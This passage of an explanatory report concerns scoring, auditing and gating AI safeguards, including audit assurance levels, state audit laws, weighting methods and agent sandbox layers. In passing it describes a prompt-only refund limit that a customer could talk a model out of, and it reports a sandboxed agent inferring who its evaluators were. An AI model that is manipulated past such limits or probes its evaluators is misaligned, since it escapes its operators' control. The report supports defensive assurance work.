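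When NIST (2021) announced the draft of the guide's current revision, it cautioned that control assessments are not about checklists or simple pass/fail results. A checklist with the line "daily limit set in payment service" would have missed the supplier's invoice, but a criterion that names the property, and not just one mechanism, would have covered it.

The guide also gives each method two attributes, depth and coverage, which help define the level of effort. Here, greater depth could mean reading the code that applies the limit as well as the setting, and greater coverage checking every purchasing agent instead of one. Pillitteri, the NIST author responsible for the revision, describes its procedures as customisable. That suits organisations with different risks, but two assessors who choose different depths can reach different answers about the same system. A scorecard should therefore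 set the depth and coverage in advance.

### Present, absent and not shown

An assessor needs evidence for "absent" as well as for "present". The €510 order that went through is evidence that the agent has no limit on its total spending. A production configuration without a limit would be evidence that the payment service has none. If the assessor has simply found no sign of a limit, the answer is "not shown", unless they have checked every place the limit could be.

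Eslamimehr uses a similar set of answers for software that monitors an AI system while it runs. The monitor reports a rule as satisfied only if no later event could break it, and as violated only if no later event could bring the system back into compliance. Otherwise, the result is undetermined. This third answer reflects uncertainty about the future, whereas "not shown" reflects gaps in the evidence.

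A scorecard that merges "absent" and "not shown" into a single "no" can give the same score to systems with different safeguards. For example, three developers could each score seven out of ten on the same criteria. Avery's system has seven of the safeguards, and Avery lets the assessor inspect everything. Blake's system has the same seven, but Blake provides evidence only for those. Casey's system has all ten, but Casey keeps the evidence for three of them secret for security reasons.

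With a merged "no", all three developers get seven yeses and three noes. This discourages silence, because Blake gains nothing by it and Casey could improve the result by showing more. But it also misleads readers into thinking that Casey's system lacks three safeguards that it has.

With separate answers, the scorecard no longer makes a false claim about Casey. But Avery has three safeguards marked "absent", while Blake has three marked "not shown". Their systems are identical, and Blake looks better only because Blake hid the gaps. Other developers will notice this and have a reason not to disclose their own missing safeguards.

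The assessor can reduce this reward by recording whether the developer refused to provide the missing evidence, the assessor didn't ask for it, or it doesn't exist. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, meaning that auditors would treat the refusal as a sign that the evidence would have been unfavourable. They say this is established practice in other fields, citing two standards for financial audits. They also want a fair process for settling disputes. Blake would then have to explain the three gaps, and Casey could show the secret evidence to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. How much a missing answer should change the overall score is a separate decision.

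### Checking that assessors agree

Before relying on a scorecard, its authors should have two assessors answer the same criteria from the same evidence without conferring. In this invented case, the assessors answered 40 yes/no criteria:

| | Second assessor: yes | Second assessor: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: yes | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| First assessor: no | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 40 |

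They agreed on 32 of the 40, or 80%. This figure overstates how well the criteria work, because two people who both answer yes most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would have agreed if each had given the same number of yeses and noes but distributed them at random. The first assessor answered yes to 27 of the 40 criteria and the second to 25, so they would both have said yes on 27/40 × 25/40, or 42.2%, of the criteria. They would both have said no on 13/40 × 15/40, or 12.2%. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, about 54.4%, which gives:

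> kappa = (0.800 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These assessors achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. That is a poor result for presence tests, where both assessors look at the same exported settings. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 40 criteria, and the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.83.

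Kappa can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose the assessors both said yes on 31 criteria, both said no on one, and disagreed on four in each direction. They would again agree on 80%, but kappa would fall to 0.09, because two people who say yes that often would agree on 78% by chance. The authors should publish the table with kappa so that readers can tell whether a low value comes from careless assessors or from a system that has almost every safeguard.

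The calculation also works with three possible answers. Chance agreement then includes a third product, for the criteria both assessors would have marked "not shown".

The eight disagreements are more useful than the statistic for improving the scorecard. If the first assessor marked five criteria as met because a design specification was available, but the second wanted to see the configuration, the criteria should state more clearly what evidence counts. The assessors should then repeat the comparison with the rewritten criteria on a different system, since they will remember what they agreed about the first.

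High agreement between assessors doesn't show that their answers are correct. If two assessors both read the staging configuration by mistake, they can report the same limit even though the production system doesn't have it.

### AI Assurance Levels

An outside assessor can usually read a company's public statements but needs the company's cooperation to see the configuration or logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can justify. They define frontier AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

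| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on or off; an overview of the safeguards; written statements from the company | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals; all safeguards, with the ability to remove them; samples of logs; past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
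| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals of every model; detailed logs; internal messages about safety and security; any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs from the whole infrastructure; deployment configurations; buildings and staff at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

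A presence test improves most between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can switch a classifier off and see whether the system starts answering dangerous requests, which is good evidence that the classifier exists in the version under test. But at this level, auditors largely accept the company's statements about everything else. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they check that the systems they examine are the ones the company has deployed. A scorecard could report the level beside each answer, so that readers don't give a "present" from a three-week audit the same weight as one from a year of monitoring.

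Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if significant investment began soon.

Companies can object that an audit exposes trade secrets, or details that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share such material with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. An AI auditor could work on the company's premises or on a monitored, company-owned laptop, under a confidentiality agreement with penalties for leaks. An audit could also use a "clean room", an isolated environment where a few people can analyse confidential data, as companies planning a merger do. The company could also divide the work among several auditors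 so that each sees only part of the material.

This reply is convincing for a safeguard like a spending limit, because an auditor can read the settings on a company laptop and leave without a copy. It is weaker for model weights. The most promising method for weights is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that can run a test without either side seeing the other's material. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside production. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that information could leak between competitors that use the same auditor.

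They propose limiting the cost by using the cheaper levels where a mistake would do less harm. Automation could also reduce the cost, although they concede that spending more on computing power for audits may cancel out the savings. They attach "very high uncertainty" to all the estimates, which are for audits of entire AI systems or companies. Checking one spending limit would presumably take only days.

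An auditor with full access may still hesitate to report bad news about a paying client. Under the proposal, AAL-1 auditors only have to make standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they must also wait before moving between auditing a company and working for it, and must not depend too heavily on one client for revenue. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or certify products, and these organisations could gain from more demand for audits.

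### Machine-readable evidence

An auditor may receive a scanned policy from one developer and a spreadsheet from another as evidence of the same safeguard. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose that AI developers record this evidence in OSCAL, a NIST format for describing controls and their test results. FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services, already requires OSCAL. An OSCAL file can contain the criterion, the test plan, the result and a list of repairs for anything that failed.

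The proposal adds 16 properties for AI, including the quantity to measure, the threshold, the justification for that threshold and the risk it addresses. One property, the enforcement mode, indicates what happens when a test fails: "monitor" records the failure, "warn" sends an alert and "block" stops the process. This property is useful for a presence test because a spending limit in "monitor" mode would record an agent's overspending but wouldn't prevent it.

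The system works in three layers:

1. **Policy:** a compliance officer writes the criteria in a file, which the developers store with the source code.
2. **Evidence:** while the model trains, software records such things as the versions of the programs in use and the hashes of the data and the finished model.
3. **Enforcement:** software calculates each quantity, compares it with the threshold and writes the result in OSCAL.

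To make sure the evidence doesn't describe the wrong copy of the model, an assessor can calculate the deployed model's hash and check that it matches the one in the evidence.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested the system on a medical imaging model and a credit-scoring model. For the credit model, they used a public set of 1,000 German loan records and five criteria. Four criteria passed. The fifth, which compared outcomes for different age groups in the training data, failed with a ratio of 0.286, where the policy required more than 0.50. This failure would have stopped the training in "block" mode, and the software added it to the list of repairs.

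The same comparison for men and women passed with a ratio of 0.818, just above the threshold of 0.80. But the breakdown by group gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would have failed. The two ratios may come from different subsets or definitions. A program that reads only the word "pass" would not detect the discrepancy, so someone still has to check how the software calculated the ratio.

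The software is also less suited to the purchasing agent. It gathers evidence before a system goes on the market, but a spending limit operates after that and would need separate monitoring. The software records each finding as either "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with no separate result for "not shown". Because the developer runs the software and stores its output, an independent assessor would have to confirm that nobody had altered either.

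### Audit laws in Illinois and California

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers. It is the first to require them to hire independent auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028.

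The audit requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each must hire an auditor every year, under these conditions:

- **Independence:** neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- **Competence:** the auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
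- **Access:** the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
- **Report:** the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses its internal controls in detail, and explains the methods and the kinds of information behind the conclusions.
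- **Publication:** within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification, but the auditor largely verifies that the developer complies with its own safety framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as security for model weights, but leaves the developer to choose most of the safeguards. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor could therefore find that a developer fully complies with a weak framework.

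The law doesn't expressly require auditors to test a running system. It requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices but doesn't name any. Readers will have to check the section on methods to find out whether the auditor inspected configurations or only read documents, and the developer may have redacted parts of that section.

SB 315 makes public statements somewhat better evidence that a safeguard exists. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has implemented its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine for doing so, or for skipping the audit, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum first fine is about what Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit would cost. The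 law also requires large developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but doesn't specify a format.

California's new law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (statute reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 doesn't itself require any company to have an audit. The governor signed it together with SB 813, which, Ramos reports, establishes a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law.

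To register, auditors must describe their services, list any certifications, and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The agency must state on the registry that registration is not an endorsement. It can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors can't assess a system or control that they materially helped to design, build or operate. Nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, if the report covers the required subjects.

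Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must include the results and supporting documents, and say whether the company has followed its internal safety standards. It must also describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". This comes close to a legal duty to record "not shown". The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The report goes to the company that commissioned the audit, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it.

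## From yes/no answers to a verdict

A finished scorecard is a list of answers, but the person who asked for it usually has to make one decision, such as whether to let an agent handle real money. The same answers can support opposite decisions, depending on how someone combines them.

Suppose a shop is choosing between two customer-service agents that can issue refunds. An assessor checks both on ten criteria, given here in short form. The shop considers the first three critical.

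| | Criterion | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Refund limit (critical):** the payment service refuses any refund above €200 that an employee hasn't approved | No | Yes |
| 2 | **Customer separation (critical):** the database refuses any query about a customer who isn't logged in | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | **Emergency stop (critical):** an operator can end all the agent's processes and revoke its credentials within 60 seconds | Yes | Yes |
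| 4 | **Network limit:** the firewall refuses connections to addresses that aren't on a written list | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | **Protected logs:** the agent's account can't edit or delete the record of its actions | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | **Protected passwords:** the login service keeps the agent's passwords where the model can't read them | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | **Protected instructions:** the agent's account can't edit its own prompt | Yes | Yes |
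| 8 | **Session limit:** the host machine ends any session after 30 minutes | Yes | No |
| 9 | **Email limit:** the mail service sends a customer no more than five messages a day | Yes | No |
| 10 | **Version lock:** the agent can't start with a model that the developer hasn't approved | Yes | No |

Agent A's only refund limit is a line in its prompt telling the model not to refund more than €200. A customer who persuades the model to ignore that rule could receive €5,000, whereas Agent B's payment service would refuse the payment. Agent B has more gaps, but the shop could tolerate the results for a while, such as a session that runs all night or a customer who gets dozens of emails.

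### Averages and weights

The simplest verdict is the share of criteria that each agent passes. Agent A scores 90% and Agent B scores 70%, so the shop would choose Agent A, even though it can be talked into a €5,000 refund.

This average gives a limit on emails the same weight as a limit on refunds. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country indexes written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that equal weights are still weights, and that all weights are essentially value judgements.

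The weights also depend on how the list is divided into questions. Splitting the fifth criterion into one question about editing logs and another about deleting them would count logs twice. The OECD warns that two closely correlated indicators can double-count the same thing, but it advises against relying on the correlation alone. In one index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they may still measure different things. Similarly, careful developers may tend to build both a refund limit and a separation between customers, but a scorecard needs both because they prevent different harms.

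The shop could instead give each critical criterion a weight of *w* and every other criterion a weight of 1. Agent A passes two critical criteria and seven others, while Agent B passes three critical criteria and four others, so their scores are:

> Agent A = (2w + 7) / (3w + 7)
>
> Agent B = (3w + 4) / (3w + 7)

The denominators are the same, so Agent B scores higher when 3*w* + 4 is greater than 2*w* + 7, that is, when *w* is greater than 3.

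| Weight of each critical criterion | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 85% | 77% |
| 3 | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 77% | 86% |
| 10 | 73% | 92% |

Someone who preferred Agent A could choose a weight of 2, someone who preferred Agent B could choose 5, and neither number is obviously wrong. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) propose a scorecard that gives one release of an AI agent a level from 0 to 7. They weight its criteria 3, 2 or 1 according to how much harm a weakness could cause, and they chose these weights by their own judgement, without consulting outside experts. Agents A and B would tie under a 3-to-1 weighting if the seven ordinary criteria above all counted as low-harm.

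Agent A passes two of the three critical criteria, so its score never falls below two-thirds, however heavily those criteria are weighted. If the shop set the pass mark at 70%, Agent A would still pass unless each critical criterion counted more than 21 times as much as an ordinary one.

### How strength in one place hides absence in another

Agent A's high score is an example of compensation, in which strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. Every weighted average allows this. The OECD explains that the weights work as trade-offs, though people usually choose them to express importance. A weight of 3 on the refund limit means the shop would give up that limit in exchange for the session limit, the email limit and the version lock. A manager who proposed that weight probably meant only that the refund limit matters a lot.

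In the handbook's example, two countries score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four indicators. Both average 6, though the first scores only 1 on three of the four. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, reduces how much a high score can make up for low ones. It gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6. But it doesn't work for yes/no answers. If a "no" counts as zero, a single "no" makes the product zero, so Agents A and B would both score zero.

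Compensation also occurs in assessments of real software. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) rated five open-source AI projects on up to 15 controls. They used these ratings to score the feasibility of each of 54 attack techniques from 0 to 3, then added up the scores. They then recalculated the totals as if each project had raised a shared set of up to eight controls to the top rating.

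All five totals improved by 7% to 18%, but every project still had at least one attack technique at the highest level of feasibility. In KServe, a tool for running AI models, 19 techniques were at that level both before and after the improvements. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so the better total could reassure KServe's users even though the easiest attacks are no harder.

### Gates

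A gate is a criterion that a system must pass regardless of its score on the others. If the shop treats the three critical criteria as gates, Agent A fails because it has no refund limit outside the model, and Agent B passes. The shop can still report Agent B's 70% alongside the pass, so that nobody overlooks the three missing safeguards.

A criterion should be a gate if the shop would refuse to use an agent that had every safeguard except that one. With an average, such an agent could still pass on the strength of its other safeguards. The shop should choose its gates before it sees any results, since it will otherwise be tempted to drop one that its favourite agent fails.

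A gate can allow alternatives. Huang and colleagues divide the controls behind each defence into mandatory ones, where the lowest rating counts, and compensating ones, where the highest does. The shop could insist on the emergency stop but accept either a check in the payment service or an approval step at the bank as its refund limit.

Too many gates make a scorecard useless for comparison. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all five projects received the worst possible total both before and after the improvements. They suggest trying the rules on a few representative projects first. If more than about 90% of techniques come out at the worst level for most of those projects, the rules are too strict to tell the projects apart. That advice makes sense for comparing systems, but when the decision is whether to use one at all, failing every system may be the right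 result. For example, the shop needs to know if no agent on the market has a refund limit.

Naik and colleagues combine the two approaches. An agent earns levels through its weighted score, but gates cap the level it can receive. For example, an agent rated weak on any of six safety criteria can't rise above level 1, though one of the criteria applies only to agents that run code. When they applied the scorecard to 30 public agents, the gates determined the level of 29 and the score determined the level of only one. These results are better evidence about the scorecard than about the agents, because its developers ran the assessment themselves with language models as judges, changed the rules after seeing earlier results, and haven't yet validated the levels.

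Which method to use depends on the decision. Gates suit a decision about whether to go ahead, where one missing safeguard is reason enough to say no. If two agents pass all the gates, weights can help the shop choose between them, provided it would accept the trade-offs. A developer that wants to know whether each release has fewer gaps than the last can count the yeses, as long as the list of criteria stays the same and someone watches the critical ones separately.

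### Reporting missing answers as a range

The shop later considers a third agent, C, and uses a longer list of 12 criteria. The assessor finds five safeguards present and three absent, and marks the other four "not shown". Depending on how many of those four are present, Agent C has between 5 and 9 of the 12 safeguards, so its score should be reported as a range, "between 42% and 75%".

A range also prevents false rankings. Another agent with 8 of the 12 safeguards and complete evidence would score 67%. Agent C might score higher or lower, and the shop can't tell which until it sees more evidence.

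Leaving out the four missing answers gives 5 out of 8, or 63%, but assumes that the safeguards without answers are present about as often as the others. The OECD cautions that discarding incomplete records gives an unbiased result only if the gaps occur at random. Its example of non-random gaps is household income, which richer households are less likely to report, and it notes that no statistical test can detect such a pattern. Developers also have a reason to keep quiet about safeguards they never built, so the true figure for Agent C is probably below 63%, though it could be higher if the developer is only being secretive.

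Naik and colleagues also report a range for the score, but they use the equivalent of the 63% as its upper end. That understates the uncertainty, since the safeguards with missing answers could all be present.

A missing answer matters more at a gate. If the refund limit is one of the four safeguards not shown, Agent C has neither passed nor failed, so the verdict should be "undetermined". The shop would be wise not to let the agent issue refunds until it knows whether the limit exists, but it shouldn't tell others that the agent has no limit.

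Readers could easily confuse a missing answer with a failed requirement, as the 30 public agents illustrate. Naik and colleagues couldn't settle the level of 12 agents, so they reported a range for each and used its lower end as the headline. Nine agents had a headline level of 0, though none of them had failed a basic requirement. The relevant files existed, but they weren't in the limited selection that the method gives the judges. If the gates had ignored missing answers, only one of the 30 agents would have been at level 0. A reader who sees "level 0" without the range would draw the wrong conclusion about most of the nine.

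Huang and colleagues are harsher and rate any control without evidence as 0. They acknowledge that this may make attacks look more feasible than they are, because companies keep much of the evidence, such as records of emergency drills, outside their public code.

### Grading the answers

To record the differences of degree that yes/no answers leave out, Huang and colleagues rate each control from 0 to 3, with a short description of every level. Four of their 62 controls look like this, slightly paraphrased:

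| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way for outsiders to report security flaws | None | Policy only | Staff actively receive reports | Staff sort reports and have agreed response times |
| Restrictions on diagnostic tools | None | A document exists, but nothing enforces it | Access depends on role or environment | Signature, approval and audit |
| Red-line configuration | None | Draft | Approved | Enforced in tooling |
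| Limit on the rate of requests | None | Fixed limit | Limit for each customer | Limit adapts to conditions |

In the first three rows, a written policy ranks below a measure that people or software carry out. This lets an assessor give a developer some credit for a plan without treating it as a working safeguard.

The same number means different things in different rows. In the row for diagnostic tools, a document that nothing enforces gets a 1. In the row for request limits, a fixed limit also gets a 1, though it is a structural safeguard if software enforces it. A red line that is approved but not enforced gets a 2. To use these ratings to test whether a safeguard is present, an assessor would need a different cut-off for each row: 1 for request limits, 2 for diagnostic tools and 3 for red lines. Adding up the ratings counts unenforced documents together with working safeguards.

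Grading can also bring compensation back in. Suppose the shop rates its agents from 0 to 3 and gives Agent A a 1 for the refund limit in its prompt. If its other nine safeguards all earn a 3, its score rises from 90% to 28 out of 30, or 93%. Naik and colleagues deal with this by limiting any rule that exists only in a prompt to a rating of 1 and requiring at least a 2 to pass a safety gate. (They added the limit after the judges had done most of their work, and none of the judges received it.)

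But grading can show improvements that a yes/no answer would miss. Huang and colleagues made a copy of vLLM, another tool for running AI models, and added an automatic security scan that runs whenever someone changes the code. The rating for vulnerability scanning rose from 2 to 3. A yes/no check for whether the project had a scan would have given the same result before and after.

Assessors agree less often on an exact rating than on a yes/no answer. Two assessors independently rated 15 controls on both KServe and vLLM, and gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases. In 11 of the other 12, their ratings were one level apart. Converting their published ratings to yes/no answers raises agreement to 23 cases if a 1 counts as "yes", and to 25 if "yes" requires at least a 2.

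Part of that gain is automatic, because two people are more likely to agree by chance when they have only two answers to choose from. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, still rises from 0.41 for the exact ratings to 0.52 and 0.63 for the two yes/no versions. But if near misses count as partial agreement, kappa for the graded ratings is 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much they count. This evidence comes from only one pair of assessors and two projects, but it suggests that the disagreements added by grading are mostly small. A small disagreement can still decide whether a system passes if the two ratings fall on opposite sides of a gate.

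The assessors disagreed most where documents described a practice but the project's files contained no sign of it. The worst case was vulnerability scanning in KServe, which one assessor rated 0 and the other 2. The rubric therefore needed its clearest wording on the difference between a stated policy and a structural safeguard, which is also the distinction that matters most in a presence test.

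Yes/no answers don't guarantee agreement either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined how people and language models judge agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. People who labelled whether an agent had complied with the policy agreed in only 65% to 74% of cases. To answer, they had to interpret the policy document, imagine what the agent should have done and then assess the result. Their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. The researchers recommend turning each clause of the policy into a condition that someone can check against individual events.

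A scorecard can apply the same idea to degrees of strength by replacing a rating with a series of yes/no questions. For the refund limit, these could be:

1. Does the prompt or a written policy contain a limit?
2. Does the payment service enforce it?
3. Does the payment service also refuse several small refunds that together exceed the limit?

Agent A would get one yes. An agent that stops a single €5,000 refund but allows 25 refunds of €200 would get two yeses. The answer to the second question can determine whether the agent passes, and the other answers record how far the developer has got. Assessors who disagree can see which fact is in dispute.

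### Checking how much the verdict depends on the rules

A sensitivity check repeats the calculation with different but reasonable choices to see whether the verdict changes. The OECD lists seven choices to vary:

- which indicators to include;
- the possible errors in the data;
- how to fill in missing data;
- how to put the indicators on a common scale;
- the method for setting weights;
- the method for combining the indicators;
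- the weights themselves, within a plausible range.

Yes/no answers are already on a common scale, and most of the other scoring choices are easy to test by hand. If the shop removes any one of the ten criteria and takes a simple average, Agent A still wins. A tie requires removing at least two. Without the session limit and the email limit, for instance, both agents pass seven of eight. Raising the weight of the critical criteria from 2 to 4 reverses the ranking, and so does applying the gates, so testing only removals would make the ranking look more robust than it is. The shop should publish these reversals with the scores so that readers know the choice between the agents depends on how much a refund limit matters.

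Gates are more sensitive than the simple average to mistakes by the assessor. A wrong answer to any question changes the average by 10 percentage points, but a wrong answer about the emergency stop would change Agent B's verdict from pass to fail. It therefore makes sense to require the strongest evidence for the gates, such as exported settings together with a live probe, and to have a second assessor check them.

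Naik and colleagues tested their own rules with 2,000 random variations. Changing the weights, the credit for different kinds of evidence and similar settings altered the final level of at most one of the 30 agents. When they also changed the gate thresholds, the ratings required to pass each gate, a median of 10 agents changed level. The gates had removed most of the weights' influence, but the results now depended on the thresholds, which the team had also chosen by its own judgement.

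The choice of evidence mattered just as much. When a second panel of judges assessed the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In a separate comparison of 22 agents, where a different panel usually saw a different selection of files, only 11 levels matched, about as many as chance would produce. A sensitivity check that starts from finished answers can't detect the effect of file selection, so a second assessor should gather the evidence from scratch at least once.

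### What a published result must include

A score of 70% on its own tells a reader very little about Agent B. A usable result for the shop's assessment might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Customer-service agent B, release 5.0 |
| Configuration | Live settings for the shop's European customers |
| Date | 14–16 September 2026 |
| Assessor | An outside firm, paid by the shop |
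| Scorecard | Version 2, with the full wording of all ten criteria |
| Answers | Seven present, three absent, none not shown, with each answer listed |
| Gates and weights | Criteria 1 to 3 are gates; all ten count equally towards the score; the shop fixed both on 1 September |
| Verdict | Passes every gate; scores 70%; ranks above Agent A only with gates or with a weight above 3 on the critical criteria |
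| Evidence | For each answer, the kind of evidence and a reference to the stored copy |

The individual answers are the most valuable part, because readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own. A hospital buying the same agent might give refunds no weight and treat the separation between customers as its only gate. The OECD likewise recommends breaking an index down into its parts to see whether a few indicators dominate the result.

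The evidence entry should describe what the assessor saw, such as "exported settings and a refused test refund", even when the material is confidential. Naik and colleagues require the report to state what share of ratings rests on each kind of evidence, and they also want it to state the assessor's relationship to the developer. They let the developer dispute any rating, with the dispute, the assessor's reply and any change recorded in the report.

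Huang and colleagues guard against unannounced changes to the scoring by recording an identifier and a hash for the complete set of scoring rules in each assessment. If the shop later turned the refund limit into an ordinary criterion, the hash would no longer match, and readers would know not to compare the new scores with the old ones.

A result also needs an expiry rule. Under Naik and colleagues' rules, a result applies only to the release the assessor examined, and anyone who wants to reuse it after twelve months has to repeat the assessment. Agent B's pass would lapse as soon as the developer replaced release 5.0.

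## Scoring the sandboxes that contain AI agents

A sandbox is an environment where an agent can run programs and edit files but has limited access to anything outside. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents*, it typically provides a filesystem, a command line, installed software, the data for the task and controlled access to other systems. One sandbox can therefore contain several safeguards, and a customer who is told only that "our agent runs in a sandbox" doesn't know which ones.

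Sandbox designs also differ greatly, especially in how they treat the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls programs' access to memory, files and hardware. A container keeps the agent's programs apart from others on the same machine, but they all share one kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so a program that defeats that kernel still has to get out of the virtual machine. In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which announces a scoring system he created, Fahmy points out that developers call both designs "sandboxed" and sometimes use the word for little more than a setting that makes a folder read-only.

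Even inside a sandbox, an agent may learn things its operators would rather keep private. The UK's AI Security Institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, according to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*

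### Seven layers and a strength scale

Fahmy's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, published in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores each one separately. The table gives a weaker and a stronger mechanism for each layer, with each mechanism's strength in brackets.

| Layer | Question | Weaker mechanism | Stronger mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host machine? | A container (2) | A microVM (4) |
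| 2. Resource limits | Can it use up the processor, memory, disk or time? | A time limit on each session (2) | Memory and processors fixed when the virtual machine starts (4) |
| 3. Filesystem | What can it read, write and delete? | A virtual filesystem run by ordinary software (2) | A separate disk (4) |
| 4. Network | What can it communicate with? | Proxy settings that a program can ignore (1) | No network device (4) |
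| 5. Credentials | Can it see passwords and keys? | A filter on which ones reach the agent (2) | A service outside the sandbox that adds them to requests (4) |
| 6. Action governance | What can it do with the access it has? | A list of banned commands (1) | The agent can only describe the result it wants, and can't carry it out (3) |
| 7. Observability | Can people see what it did? | Records of when sessions start and end (1) | A full record, including network traffic (3) |

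Strength runs from 0 to 4. Suppose a program that the agent runs tries to send a file to a forbidden address:

- **0, none:** the file goes out.
- **1, cooperative:** the settings tell programs to send their traffic through a proxy, which would refuse the file, but this program ignores the settings and connects directly.
- **2, software-enforced:** separate software intercepts all traffic and refuses the file. The agent can't get around it from inside the sandbox, but the operator can change its rules.
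- **3, kernel-enforced:** the kernel refuses the connection, and not even the operator can weaken the restriction during the session.
- **4, structural:** the sandbox has no network device, so the program has nothing to connect with.

Fahmy calls only level 4 "structural", but levels 2 and 3 are structural safeguards too, because they work regardless of what the model outputs. The main boundary for a presence test is therefore between levels 1 and 2. A developer who scores 1 has installed something, but it works only if the agent's programs cooperate.

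The boundary between 2 and 3 is less clear. Fahmy gives firewall rules in the Linux kernel a 3, but an administrator can usually change such rules while the sandbox is running, which is what defines a 2. Two assessors could therefore justify different scores for the same firewall. They would probably agree if they instead answered two yes/no questions, whether the agent can bypass the firewall and whether the operator can change it during a session.

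A separate granularity score from 0 to 3 measures how finely the operator can adjust a layer. An on/off switch gets a 1 and a list of permitted addresses gets a 2. A 3 requires rules that depend on the content of a request, such as allowing the agent to read records on a website but not delete them. Fahmy writes the two scores together, so 2.3 means a strength of 2 and a granularity of 3. Each product also has tags for the computers it runs on.

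The taxonomy gives human approval no score because, in Fahmy's view, the person provides the control, not the sandbox. That seems too strict when software makes the agent wait. In the refund example, the payment service blocks anything above €200 until an employee approves it, whatever the model outputs.

### When data theft counts as addressed

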